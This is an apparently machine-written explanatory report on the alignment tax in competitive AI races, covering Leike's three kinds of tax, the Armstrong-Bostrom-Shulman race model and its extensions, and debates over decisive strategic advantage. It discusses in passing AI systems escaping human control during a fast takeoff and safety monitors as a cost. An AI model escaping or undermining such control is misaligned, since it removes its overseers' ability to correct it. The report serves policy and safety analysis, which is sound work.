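# How small an alignment tax must be to survive a winner-take-all race

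## What the tax is, and how to measure it against a lead

An alignment tax is what a developer gives up, in capability, time or computing power, to make an AI system safe. Alignment means getting a system to reliably do what its developers and users intend. Most known ways of doing this impose some tax, such as extra training, longer testing before release, a monitor that runs beside the model, or refusals where a less careful product would answer. A company with no rivals could accept whatever tax it thought safety was worth, but the companies and states now building advanced AI have rivals, and some of them suspect that whoever first builds a powerful enough system will stay ahead for good. If a developer believes this, rightly or not, then every week it spends on safety also seems to raise its chance of losing. How large a tax such a developer will accept is mostly a question of game theory,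 though experiments and the recent conduct of AI laboratories are now relevant too.

### A term with a wide and a narrow meaning

Wiktionary traces the first known use of *alignment tax* to a talk that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave in San Francisco on 29 August 2019. Christiano described the tax as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment" and credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. The term was soon linked to competition. OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions, warned in a passage Wiktionary also quotes that a tax encourages people to use models "that are unaligned but more capable on these tasks".

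EA Forum's *Alignment tax* entry, which gives "safety tax" as a synonym, follows Christiano in listing two responses. Developers can find ways to bear the tax, for instance by all agreeing to do so, or researchers can find ways to reduce it. LessWrong's *Alignment tax* entry describes the two extremes: with no tax, nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system, while at the maximum, aligning a system destroys all of its usefulness, so the only choice is between unaligned AI and none. The tax can also be negative. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) gives the example of self-driving cars, which few people will buy unless they are safe as well as capable. Where that holds, a race gives developers no reason to neglect safety.

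Machine-learning researchers now mostly use the term more narrowly, for capabilities that a model loses in training. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) lists weaker scores on reasoning tests, worse calibration (the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy) and less varied output. Another 2026 paper, *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, measures the tax as a net drop in test scores. It compares the base version of Gemma 4, which had only its initial training on text, with the version produced by post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. Of 121,305 test items in many languages, 14.5% went from right to wrong after post-training and 2.9% went from wrong to right, for a net tax of 11.6 percentage points. Even for one model on one kind of test, the tax varied by language, with a loss rate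 of 8.0% in the best-resourced languages and 25.4% in the least-resourced.

That figure also counts every effect of post-training as part of the alignment tax, though much of post-training makes a model usable rather than safe. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) handles this better by using a model without safety training as the baseline and measuring how much less helpful the aligned model is on harmless requests. It calls the result "Safety Cost" and reserves "Safety Tax" for lost reasoning ability. Either way, the result is in test points, which don't measure how far a developer will fall behind a rival.

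### Three kinds of tax, and a price in compute

In the essay *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, alignment researcher Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, came closer to a usable unit. A performance tax is the capability lost relative to an unaligned baseline. A development tax is the effort and money spent on alignment, such as researchers' time, computing power and pay for human feedback. A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time it takes to turn a pretrained model into one aligned well enough to release.

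Leike's own figures show how different the three taxes can be. Leike's rough guess is that InstructGPT's development tax was 5–20% of what its parent model, GPT-3, had cost to develop. Most of that would have been the same for a model ten times larger or smaller. The time-to-deployment tax was about nine months for GPT-3 and had fallen to about three by the time of the essay, because OpenAI could reuse data and code. Leike did not expect that trend to carry over to models whose work humans struggle to check, since those will need new methods. The performance tax was negative for most uses. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

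Leike proposes measuring a positive performance tax by the extra inference compute, the computing power spent when the model answers, needed to restore the lost performance. If an aligned model needs T% more inference compute to match the unaligned one, the tax is T%. For example, if the aligned model matches the unaligned one only when it writes two answers to every question and a filter keeps the better one, it uses twice the compute, and the tax is 100%. In Leike's second example, a model needs the best of four answers on a tenth of its tasks. That is three extra answers on each of those tasks, so by the rule of the first example the tax is 3 × 10% = 30%. The essay gives 4 × 10% = 40%, a small slip that comes from counting the first answer as extra when it was needed anyway.

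The measure doesn't account for refusals. If a model declines a legitimate request, resampling may never produce an answer, and the customer may go elsewhere. Leike mentions that OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with stricter safeguards than its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney had, and that fewer people adopted it. Leike adds that this is only a correlation, since the products also differed in other ways.

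Leike writes that in a competitive market "even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive", because customers can easily switch suppliers. This is a judgment rather than a measurement, and it assumes that every company has an equally capable pretrained model, so no company has a lead it could use to offset the tax.

A very large alignment tax can be tolerable for AI systems that don't compete in the market. Leike considers systems that do alignment research inside a laboratory. If that research would cost 1% as much as developing the next model, a 1,000% tax would raise it to only 11% of the development cost. So to judge a tax, one needs to know what it is a percentage of and whether it gives rivals an advantage.

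### How a race model works

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the race model that much of the later literature extends. Each of n teams has a random capability c, between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the first AI. That AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that is equally bad for everybody.

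Each unit of safety lowers a team's score by one unit, so the safety level s is also the alignment tax t. A team with s = 0.7 has a 70% chance of a good outcome if it wins. The lead, Δ, is the gap in capability between the first and second teams before subtracting either team's tax. The maximum capability, µ, determines how large leads tend to be compared with the tax for full safety, which is 1. For two teams and µ = 5, the lead is larger than this full tax in 64% of races. For µ = 0.1, the lead never exceeds a tenth of the full tax.

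A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues call e enmity, and it is how much less a team gets when a rival wins instead. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, while at e = 1 it regards a rival's success as being as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) interprets e = 0.4 to mean that a team regards a rival's win as 40% as bad as a disaster.

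The model predicts that the teams' choices will form a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice. For example, two equally capable teams with e = 0.4, both at a safety level of 0.9, are not in equilibrium. Each wins half the time. Winning is worth 0.9 and losing is worth 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, so each team expects 0.72. If one team lowers its safety to 0.89, it wins for certain and expects 0.89. The other team then expects about 0.53, and can respond in the same way by going to 0.88.

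Neither team wants a disaster, and both would be better off if they had stayed at 0.9. But while they are exactly level, each can gain by going slightly lower than the other until both reach zero, the only equilibrium. Armstrong and colleagues also find that when µ is close to 0, so that all teams are nearly equal, the only equilibrium is to take no precautions. In such a race, the tolerable tax, meaning the largest tax a developer still bears once its rivals have responded, is zero.

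### Two things that "winner-take-all" can mean

People call a race winner-take-all for two different reasons, and a developer's willingness to pay depends on which of them applies. One is that the loser gets nothing of value, so that e is at or near 1. The other is that the slightest edge in performance wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, give the second its own parameter, m, which they call decisiveness. In their model a player's chance of winning against one rival is

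1 / (1 + exp(−m × gap)),

where the gap is the player's performance minus the rival's, after both have paid for safety. Put in a gap of 0.1. At m = 1 the better performer wins 52.5% of the time, hardly more than a coin toss. At m = 10 it wins 73% of the time, and at m = 100 it wins practically always. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect low decisiveness where a technology needs a search through many ideas before one of them works, and high decisiveness where it is an iteration of something that exists. Scaling up a familiar kind of model looks more like iteration, though AI development involves plenty of search as well.

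In the 2013 model, decisiveness is unlimited, so the highest score wins for certain, even when e is tiny and nobody much minds losing. Jensen and colleagues make nearly the opposite choice. Their losers get a payoff of 0, but a player's chance of winning is only its share of the total performance. If one of two equal developers gives up 10% of its performance for safety, its chance of winning falls from 50% to about 47%. A developer might well accept that reduction even with everything at stake, whereas under unlimited decisiveness the same sacrifice would lose it the race.

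Different policies also affect the two parameters. Bova and colleagues study a windfall clause, a promise by every developer to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. The clause doesn't change m, but it lowers e because the loser no longer loses everything. If rivals for whom e = 1 each pledge half the prize to causes they regard as 40% as bad as disaster, the paper's formula gives an effective e of 0.625.

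### Turning a tax into months

Developers usually measure their leads in months rather than as scores between 0 and 1, so a tax in compute must be converted into time to compare it with a lead. The arithmetic below is original to this report and crude, but it gives the right order of magnitude if its assumptions hold.

It starts from effective compute, which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines as training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better software. Suppose a developer's effective compute grows exponentially at a rate g. A safety measure that requires 1 + T times the compute for the same capability makes the developer wait until its effective compute has grown by that factor. The wait is

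delay = ln(1 + T) / g.

If effective compute grows tenfold a year, g is ln 10, or about 2.3. A 10% overhead then causes a delay of about 15 days, and a 100% overhead causes a delay of about 3.6 months.

| Overhead T | Growth of 5× a year | Growth of 10× a year | Growth of 50× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 days | 15 days | 9 days |
| 30% | 60 days | 42 days | 24 days |
| 100% | 5.2 months | 3.6 months | 2.1 months |
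| 900% | 17 months | 12 months | 7 months |

Tenfold growth is an assumption, and probably a cautious one. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay in Epoch AI's newsletter, gives its author's best guess that software progress adds another 10× a year, with an 80% range from 2× to 50×. Multiplying the compute growth by the bottom of that range gives the tenfold figure, and multiplying it by the best guess gives the growth rate in the last column. The product may overstate the true rate, because some of the measured software gains appear only when training runs get bigger and so partly count the same growth twice. The faster the growth, the less time a developer needs to make up for a given overhead.

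Applying the formula to Leike's measure is also imprecise, because that measure covers the compute a model uses to answer, not the compute used to train it. The conversion works here only if the cost of running a model at a given capability level falls about as fast as effective compute grows.

The overhead in the table is a one-off delay, the same length whether the race lasts one year or five. A measure that slows research itself causes a delay that grows with the length of the race. If safety rules make every step of research 10% slower, work that would have taken 18 months takes 18 / 0.9 = 20, and work that would have taken 36 months takes 40. A 10% compute overhead adds 15 days, which is more than the 10% slowdown adds in a race shorter than about four and a half months and less than it adds in a longer one. So two laboratories can both report "a 10% tax" when one means a delay of two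 weeks and the other means several months. Time-to-deployment taxes need no conversion, except that a developer can subtract the time it spends on safety work while the next model is already in training.

The same formula also gives the tax that a lead can offset. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a developer three months ahead has about 1.8 times as much as its rival. It could take on an overhead of 78% and finish at the same time as the rival.

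This break-even figure assumes that the rival doesn't react, so it is not yet the tolerable tax. A laggard that sees the leader slow down may drop its own precautions to catch up, and a leader that expects this may accept a tax of much less than 78%. Or the laggard may prefer a safe win by the leader to a reckless win of its own, which leaves the leader room to accept a tax. When teams are evenly matched and the best performer always wins, no tax above zero survives. It remains to be settled whether that happens in every race whose developers believe the winner takes everything and, if not, which taxes survive and how large a lead each of them needs.

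## The argument that the first developer wins everything

The advantage of being first with a technology usually fades. The United States tested a fission bomb in 1945, and the Soviet Union had its own by 1949. The case that AI will be different comes largely from *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom about AI that far surpasses people at nearly all mental work. Bostrom asks whether the first project to build such a system would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a technological lead large enough to dominate all rivals. If so, the loser gets nothing of value, and e, which measures how much worse losing is than winning, is at or near 1.

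### From a head start to domination

The argument begins with AI that speeds up AI research. Bostrom writes the pace of improvement as

dI/dt = O / R,

where I is the system's intelligence, O is the skilled effort going into improving it, and R is how strongly it resists improvement. While people do most of the research, O grows slowly. At some point, which Bostrom calls the crossover, the system contributes more of the effort than everyone else does. From then on every gain in I also raises O. If R stays constant, growth is exponential, and if R falls as the system improves, growth is faster than that. In one of Bostrom's illustrations, capability doubles every 18 months before the crossover. The next doubling takes 7.5 months, and within 18 months of the crossover capability has grown a thousandfold.

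Next, a small lead in time becomes a large gap in capability. Suppose two projects follow the curve in that illustration, three months apart. When the leader reaches the crossover, it is 12% more capable than the laggard. It is 1.6 times as capable a year after the crossover, 4.2 times after 17 months, and 33 times about four weeks later. The last figure is not a forecast, because the equation goes to infinity 18 months after the crossover and a real system would hit physical limits first. But whenever growth accelerates, a fixed lead in months becomes a growing ratio of capability.

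Bostrom thinks leads of a few months to a few years are normal. For six Cold War technologies, including the fusion bomb, satellites and long-range missiles, the leader was between about 1 and 60 months ahead of its nearest follower. If the takeoff from human-level AI to superintelligence lasts only days or weeks, one project will almost certainly finish before the next one starts. If it lasts decades, several projects would go through it at the same time. For the middle case, Bostrom imagines a leader six months ahead in a one-year takeoff, with nine months to the crossover and three more to superintelligence. The leader would reach superintelligence three months before its rival reached the crossover.

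Finally, the leader has to use its capability to disable rival projects or force them to submit. The closest precedent Bostrom gives is the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949, which may have been a decisive military advantage. The United States never used it that way, though Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann were among those who advocated threatening or launching a first strike.

So the argument works only if takeoff is fast compared with the leading project's head start. Diffusion must also be slow, meaning that the leader's discoveries reach its rivals more slowly than it makes new ones. And the leader must have some way to get control before its rivals can react, even if they have nuclear weapons.

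### Whether one project can pull away

The economist Robin Hanson, reviewing the book on the blog Overcoming Bias, asked how one small project could become better at innovation than the rest of the world put together. Hanson sees intelligence as a large collection of separate skills, so no single change would improve all of it. Better software also helps everyone who writes software, and a project that hides its advances loses the revenue from selling them. Parts of the review are now dated, since Hanson thought software might rival human abilities "in centuries" and the leading AI developers are no longer small. His objection still applies to a laboratory whose rivals use AI research tools nearly as good as its own.

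Paul Christiano put numbers on a similar doubt in a comment on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a post for an online reading group on the book. He argued that a team with a billion-dollar budget that became 10,000 times as productive would still have only a modest fraction of the world's output. At 1,000 times, it would be smaller than the world's militaries. Christiano agreed with Bostrom that a very fast change could be decisive, especially if it surprised most of the world, but without such a change he saw little reason to think AI was exceptional. A commenter on another post from the group, *Superintelligence 6 intelligence explosion kinetics*, called Bostrom's case for a fast takeoff weak because spare hardware and ready-made data can each give a system only one sudden boost, and both are probably used up already.

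Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, give the most careful version of the gradual-takeoff reply. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of mental work.) If levels of capability are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, people who want to race seem to imagine some level N that gives its owner dominance over anyone at level N − 1. But dominance may require a much larger gap, such as being at level 30 while rivals are at level 15. Nobody would then win by being first to any particular level, and a lead of a few months may never be enough.

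Rivals can also close the gap by theft or imitation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a scale of five security levels, the highest of which would stop a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. They put AI companies at level 2 or 3 and think a few months of quick fixes are very unlikely to raise them to level 4. A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, gets much of the leader's work at once. Rivals can also train their own models on the answers that the leader's public model gives. In a race between companies, the possibility of theft or imitation is probably the strongest reply to the winner-take-all argument, because it doesn't depend on a war or a change in how fast AI improves.

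### Whether a lead gives control

A state with much better AI would still face nuclear-armed rivals able to destroy its cities. To escape that threat, it would have to find their submarines and mobile launchers, or build a missile defence that lets nothing through. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite the political scientist James Fearon's view that countermeasures could thwart such methods even if a superintelligence devised them. They are less sure, and compare people speculating about this to gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. Even if deterrence holds between states, it does not protect a company that is losing its market.

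A rival that expects the leader to become dominant also has a reason to sabotage it, by cyberattack or by striking its data centres. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that rivals may keep pace with the leading project if they can spy on it, and may attack it if they can't. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a state going to war with a nuclear power over apparently harmless computing, and they say officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But they think a state might take the risk if the other side's AI were visibly improving itself.

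Deployment also takes time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum draw on Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe's history of earlier general-purpose technologies, according to which military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons. Robotics has progressed slowly, so a leader in software may have to wait for factories while its rivals catch up. They also argue, with direct relevance to the alignment tax, that nobody gains a decisive advantage from an AI that nobody controls, and that a very fast takeoff makes loss of control more likely.

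### A slower route to dominance

The best recent defence of a lasting lead does without a sudden leap or an attack. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) starts from the idea that after AGI a country can spend its output on more AI workers and robots, which produce more output. Growth then gets faster as the economy gets bigger. The essay models output as

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

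where Y₀ is starting output and k is a constant. Take two blocs with 55% and 45% of world output that don't trade with each other. The formula sends the larger bloc's output to infinity at a certain date. When nine tenths of the time to that date has passed, the larger bloc has 76% of world output, and when 99% has passed it has 96%.

Countries that trade grow together, so the winning bloc has to start with more than half of world output. The United States produces about a quarter, and together with its allies it produces more than half. Forethought considers the spread of AI to other countries the most serious objection. American companies would compete to sell AI services abroad, where most of the world's factories are, so most of the new machines would be built there too. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a large,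 coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading.

A commenter on LessWrong's copy of the essay, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, thinks this overestimates diffusion, since people leak and spy at a human pace. If the leader progresses at 100 times normal speed and its ideas still take a year to get out, its rivals are a century of ordinary progress behind. The commenter takes the point from Kokotajlo's *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), an argument from historical analogy in which Kokotajlo later acknowledged a big mistake. The point about leaks is good, but it applies more to know-how than to model weights, which a thief can copy all at once. Rivals' own AI would also help them copy faster.

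*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, simulates two competing economies under thousands of combinations of assumptions. The early lead fades in some simulations, but in others even a modest lead compounds into extreme dominance. AI that improves itself is enough to produce such dominance but isn't necessary, because wide deployment also yields data to learn from and profits to spend on hardware. The follower's countermeasures work best while the gap is small. Sytsma assumes that AI systems work reliably and stay under control, so the model doesn't cover what a leader risks by skipping safety work.

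A lead of a few weeks is not enough to win everything in either account. In Forethought's version, the winner also needs economic scale, allies and the will to restrict exports. A developer that expects to achieve dominance this way has less reason to fear a month's delay than one that expects Bostrom's one-year takeoff.

### What a faster takeoff does to the tax

The faster the takeoff, the larger the advantage from a given lead. A three-month lead gives a developer 1.8 times its rival's effective compute at tenfold yearly growth, 3.2 times at hundredfold growth, and 5.6 times at thousandfold. Suppose, for illustration, that dominating a rival takes three times its effective compute. A three-month lead is then too short at tenfold growth and just long enough at hundredfold. At thousandfold growth, the leader could spend a month of its lead on safety and still dominate.

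But a month's delay also loses a developer more ground when growth is faster. If it stops for a month, its rival gains 21% on it at tenfold growth, 47% at hundredfold and 78% at thousandfold. For two developers who are level, only this effect matters, and it lowers the tax they can tolerate. Both effects apply to a developer with a secure lead. Its lead still runs out after three months, however fast the takeoff, so faster growth changes only how much it loses if it has misjudged its position. The form of the tax also matters, because a 10% compute overhead takes less time to make up when growth is fast, while a month of testing by people still takes a month.

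The month may also add less safety. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study systems at each level of capability. Advocates of racing answer that more capable AI can do much of the alignment research itself. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of Situational Awareness, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner writes that "every month of lead will matter for safety too". Rendall and colleagues quote his idea that a leader could "cash in" part of its lead on extra alignment work. The leader would have to want to do this, and Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration cares whether superintelligence is properly aligned.

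### What leaders and governments believe

A developer has to choose its tax before anyone knows whether Bostrom was right. The e that affects its choice is therefore how bad the developer thinks losing would be, and a false belief that the winner takes everything lowers the tax it chooses just as much as a true one. Beliefs about rivals matter in the same way. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that a state that races may convince its opponent that racing is necessary, and so cause the race it feared.

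Many American leaders talk as if whoever wins the AI race will win everything. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission advised Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to get AGI first. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that year that democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". The U.S. government's 2025 AI Action Plan has "Winning the Race" in its title. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, who in August 2026 stressed the importance of actions that "slow geopolitical rivals".

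Such statements are weak evidence of belief, because the speakers often gain from them. OpenAI, for example, has argued that copyright rules would hurt America's chances against China. People can also want to win without expecting the winner to rule the world. Katzke and Futerman judged in late 2024 that the dominant view in American politics was still the much weaker idea that the country should keep a general technological advantage over China.

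Governments and AI developers have acted in ways that fit the weaker idea better. Rendall and colleagues note that the United States has repeatedly loosened its export controls on advanced chips, which a government expecting a decisive race would be unlikely to do. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that in 2025 governments were investing little in frontier AI, researchers still moved between rival laboratories and countries, and many leading models were free to download. Rendall and colleagues also cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's finding that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". China's public conduct can't rule out a secret project, though.

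If the alignment tax developers will accept depends on their beliefs, then making defeat look survivable should raise it. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes something close to this. It recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop counters to a rival's AI-enabled weapons, instead of staking its security on finishing first. In the race models, that would lower e.

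### Whether the case for racing defeats itself

Katzke and Futerman accept the premises of people who want to race. They assume that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, want above all to survive, and know what is at stake. From this they derive three dangers:

- **War.** If the technology can break nuclear deterrence, rivals have a reason to attack the project before it is finished.
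- **Loss of control.** Rivals could match or stop a gradual advance, so only a very rapid one would be decisive, and a rapid one leaves the least time to develop ways of controlling the system. A system that can defeat the world's militaries is also the worst one to lose control of.
- **Concentrated power.** Whoever controls the system could overpower their own country's institutions too.

They conclude that each state would prefer that nobody build superintelligence. That makes the situation a trust dilemma, in which a state does best by holding back if its rival holds back and by racing if its rival races. In a prisoner's dilemma, racing is better whatever the rival does.

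Both papers illustrate their case with payoffs. From these, we can calculate how confident a state must be that its rival will hold back before holding back is the better choice.

| Payoffs to one state | Both hold back | It races alone | It holds back alone | Both race | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum: the case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 | Never pays |
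| Same, with the dangers of a race added | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | Never pays |
| Same, with a decisive advantage in doubt | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 100% |
| Same, with the benefits of cooperation added | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 33% |
| Katzke and Futerman, corrected | 10 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 11% |

The last row is corrected because Katzke and Futerman's table gives 2 to the state that holds back alone and 0 to the state that races alone. With those payoffs, holding back would always be better and there would be no dilemma, so the two numbers were presumably swapped. Only the order of the payoffs matters to the argument, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say of theirs, and the percentages are only illustrative.

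Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that racing is no longer the dominant strategy in the third row. Strictly that is true, but racing is still never worse than holding back, and it is better if there is any chance that the rival races. So doubt about a decisive advantage does not stop the race in their example. The race stops at the next step, where they raise the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5 because cooperation would reduce the risks. A state that doesn't believe in that cooperation has no reason to raise that value.

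Katzke and Futerman's argument has two further weaknesses. First, a state might race while its rival is still unaware of the stakes, hoping to finish before the rival notices. In that case the rival is not well informed, as the argument assumes, and the racing state has no reason to fear an attack. Second, concentrated power endangers citizens but may attract the few people who would hold it. The argument about loss of control is stronger, because it follows from the speed that a decisive advantage requires. How much it should deter anyone depends on the size of the risk, on which Katzke and Futerman take no position.

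They give a numerical example in which the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China builds superintelligence, which it considers as bad as losing control. It goes ahead because 10% is the smaller risk.

Even this state, which considers losing to China as bad as a catastrophe, should accept some delay to improve safety. If a delay would halve its risk of losing control from 10% to 5%, the delay is worth it as long as it adds less than about 5.3 percentage points to the chance that China gets there first. A state that put its own risk at 1% would accept only about half a percentage point for the same halving. Confidence in its own safety work therefore reduces the tax a state will accept, just as fear of its rival does.

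## The first model: the tolerable tax is the lead divided by the cost of losing

In that example, the rival never reacts to the delay. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each of the n teams chooses its level of precautions, s, in response to the others' choices. Each team's capability, c, is equally likely to take any value from 0 to µ, and the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s, and a team values a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams.

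Bostrom retells the model in *Superintelligence*, describing precautions as a penalty on a team's performance. *Superintelligence 28*, another post for the online reading group on the book, objects that if precautions only lowered a team's performance, nobody would take any, even without rivals. In the model, precautions also protect the prize, because a winner whose AI fails gets nothing. A team that cuts its precautions is more likely to win, but also more likely to gain nothing if it wins. How much it cuts them depends on what it knows about the other teams.

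### If everyone knows the lead

Suppose that all the teams know each other's capabilities and that the leader is Δ ahead of the second team. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can still win by going just below s − Δ. Its AI would then work with a probability of about s − Δ, so that is what winning is worth to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The laggard therefore stays behind as long as

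(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, or s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader can choose a safety level of Δ/e, or full safety if Δ/e is above 1. If it chooses a higher level, the laggard overtakes it. For example, if Δ = 0.2 and e = 0.4, the leader chooses 0.5. The laggard would have to cut its own safety level to just below 0.3 to win, which would be worth slightly less to it than losing, at 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. If the leader chose 0.6 instead, the laggard could win with a safety level just under 0.4, while losing would be worth only 0.36.

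At e = 1 the laggard gets nothing if it loses, so it drops every precaution, and the leader's safety level equals its lead, 0.2. Teams further back don't change the result in either case, because they would have to cut safety even more than the second team to win.

When luck plays no part in the race, the model also has equilibria in which the leader's safety is below Δ/e. The laggard takes fewer precautions than it would want if it won, and the leader has to cut its own to stay ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues show that if luck plays any part, there is only one equilibrium. As the role of luck shrinks to nothing, the leader's safety approaches Δ/e and the laggard's approaches (1 − e)Δ/e, so Δ/e is the sensible solution to use.

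### If teams know less

At the other extreme, no team knows any capability, including its own. All the teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s − (1 − e)s = es, so the cut gains it esε/µ. But in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, it now has an extra risk ε of disaster, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost are equal at

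s = µ/(en).

Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that this assumption of ignorance was close to the truth. Organisations knew what staff and money they had, but not how hard AI was or which approach would work. The assumption is less accurate now that the leading companies build similar systems and can compare their released models.

In the middle case, each team knows its own capability x but not the others'. The most capable team wins, so a team with capability x wins with probability (x/µ)ⁿ⁻¹, and a small cut ε costs it ε times that. The cut raises its chance of winning by

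ε(n − 1)xⁿ⁻² / ((1 − s′)µⁿ⁻¹),

where s′ is how fast safety rises with capability. Multiplying this by es and setting it equal to the cost leaves es(n − 1) = x(1 − s′), and the solution is

s = x/(en − e + 1).

More capable teams take more precautions, since they can expect to win anyway. Like Δ/e, both formulas are capped at 1.

### Putting a price on safety

In the paper, full safety always costs one unit of score. To find the largest tolerable tax, that price has to vary. Armstrong and colleagues don't do this, so what follows is an extension of their model and not one of its findings. Let full safety cost t, so that a team with safety s pays ts and scores c − ts. Dividing all the scores by t doesn't change who wins, and it turns the problem back into the original one with every capability and every lead divided by t. The three safety levels are therefore also divided by t, and full safety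 survives under these conditions:

| What each team knows | Full safety survives if |
|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | t ≤ µ/(en) |
| Only its own | t ≤ x/(en − e + 1) |
| Everyone's | t ≤ Δ/e |

The last row gives the tolerable tax in a race where everyone can see who is ahead. Suppose that the lead and the tax are both in months, and that every month of safety work adds the same amount of safety. At e = 1, a leader three months ahead can bear a three-month tax. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, that equals the 78% overhead from the earlier break-even calculation. That calculation was for a rival that doesn't react, but the result still holds here when the rival reacts by dropping all its precautions.

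At e = 0.5 the same leader can bear a six-month delay, or an overhead of 216%. This delay is twice as long as its lead, but the leader still wins because the laggard gains nothing by overtaking it. To overtake, the laggard would have to skip half of the safety work, which would give it a 50% chance of disaster, and it considers the leader's win only half as bad as a disaster.

If a measure's tax t is above the limit, the leader's safety level is Δ/(et). The leader therefore gives up t times that, or Δ/e, however far the tax is above the limit. Suppose e = 1, the lead is three months and full safety would take a year. The leader does three months of the work and gets a quarter of the safety. If researchers cut the time for full safety to six months, the leader still spends three months but gets half. So a higher tax leads to less safety, but the leader never drops safety altogether unless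 its lead is zero.

### Measures that a developer uses whole or not at all

Some precautions can't be taken in part. For example, a company either waits for the result of an outside test or releases its model without it. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, give each state only two options, a complete pause or a race with a 15% risk of catastrophe, because they think governments decide this way. They accept that a third option, more safety work while development continues, would be more realistic.

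The original model can also be extended to an all-or-nothing safety measure. Two developers know that one of them is Δ ahead. Each either takes the measure, which imposes a tax t and makes its AI safe, or skips it and causes a disaster with probability p if it wins.

If t is less than Δ, the leader adopts the measure for every value of e and p. It wins even if the laggard skips the measure, so the leader would only add risk by skipping it.

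If t is more than Δ, the laggard can win by skipping while the leader pays. The payoffs are then as follows, with the leader's first:

| | Laggard pays | Laggard skips |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pays | 1, 1 − e | (1 − p)(1 − e), 1 − p |
| Leader skips | 1 − p, (1 − p)(1 − e) | 1 − p, (1 − p)(1 − e) |

When both developers pay the tax, the laggard gets 1 − e, but it could get 1 − p by skipping. Both paying is therefore an equilibrium only if p ≥ e, that is, if the laggard expects skipping to do it at least as much harm as losing the race would. Both skipping is also an equilibrium for any p, because a leader that paid alone would lose to its reckless rival, and a laggard that paid alone would lose anyway. When p is above e, both developers prefer the outcome in which both pay, but neither can safely pay unless it trusts the other to pay too. This is the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman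 describe.

If p is below e, the leader skips the measure in every equilibrium. When e = 1, the leader therefore always skips it unless doing so makes disaster certain. As the lead shrinks towards zero, even a very small tax exceeds it, and developers abandon every measure that carries a tax.

Whether a safety measure can be divided into parts therefore matters a good deal. With e = 1 and a three-month lead, a leader will run an indivisible test that takes just under three months but skip one that takes just over three. If developers could split a four-month test into parts that were each useful alone, the leader would complete three quarters of it. This gives regulators who want leaders to test even in a close race a reason to design tests in stages.

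*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 LessWrong post, also finds that mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium once the risk is high enough. But its risk threshold doesn't depend on how bad losing is, because if both sides hold back in that game, they build nothing and neither loses. If both developers instead accept an alignment tax, the leader still wins, so restraint is an equilibrium only if the laggard prefers that to a reckless win of its own.

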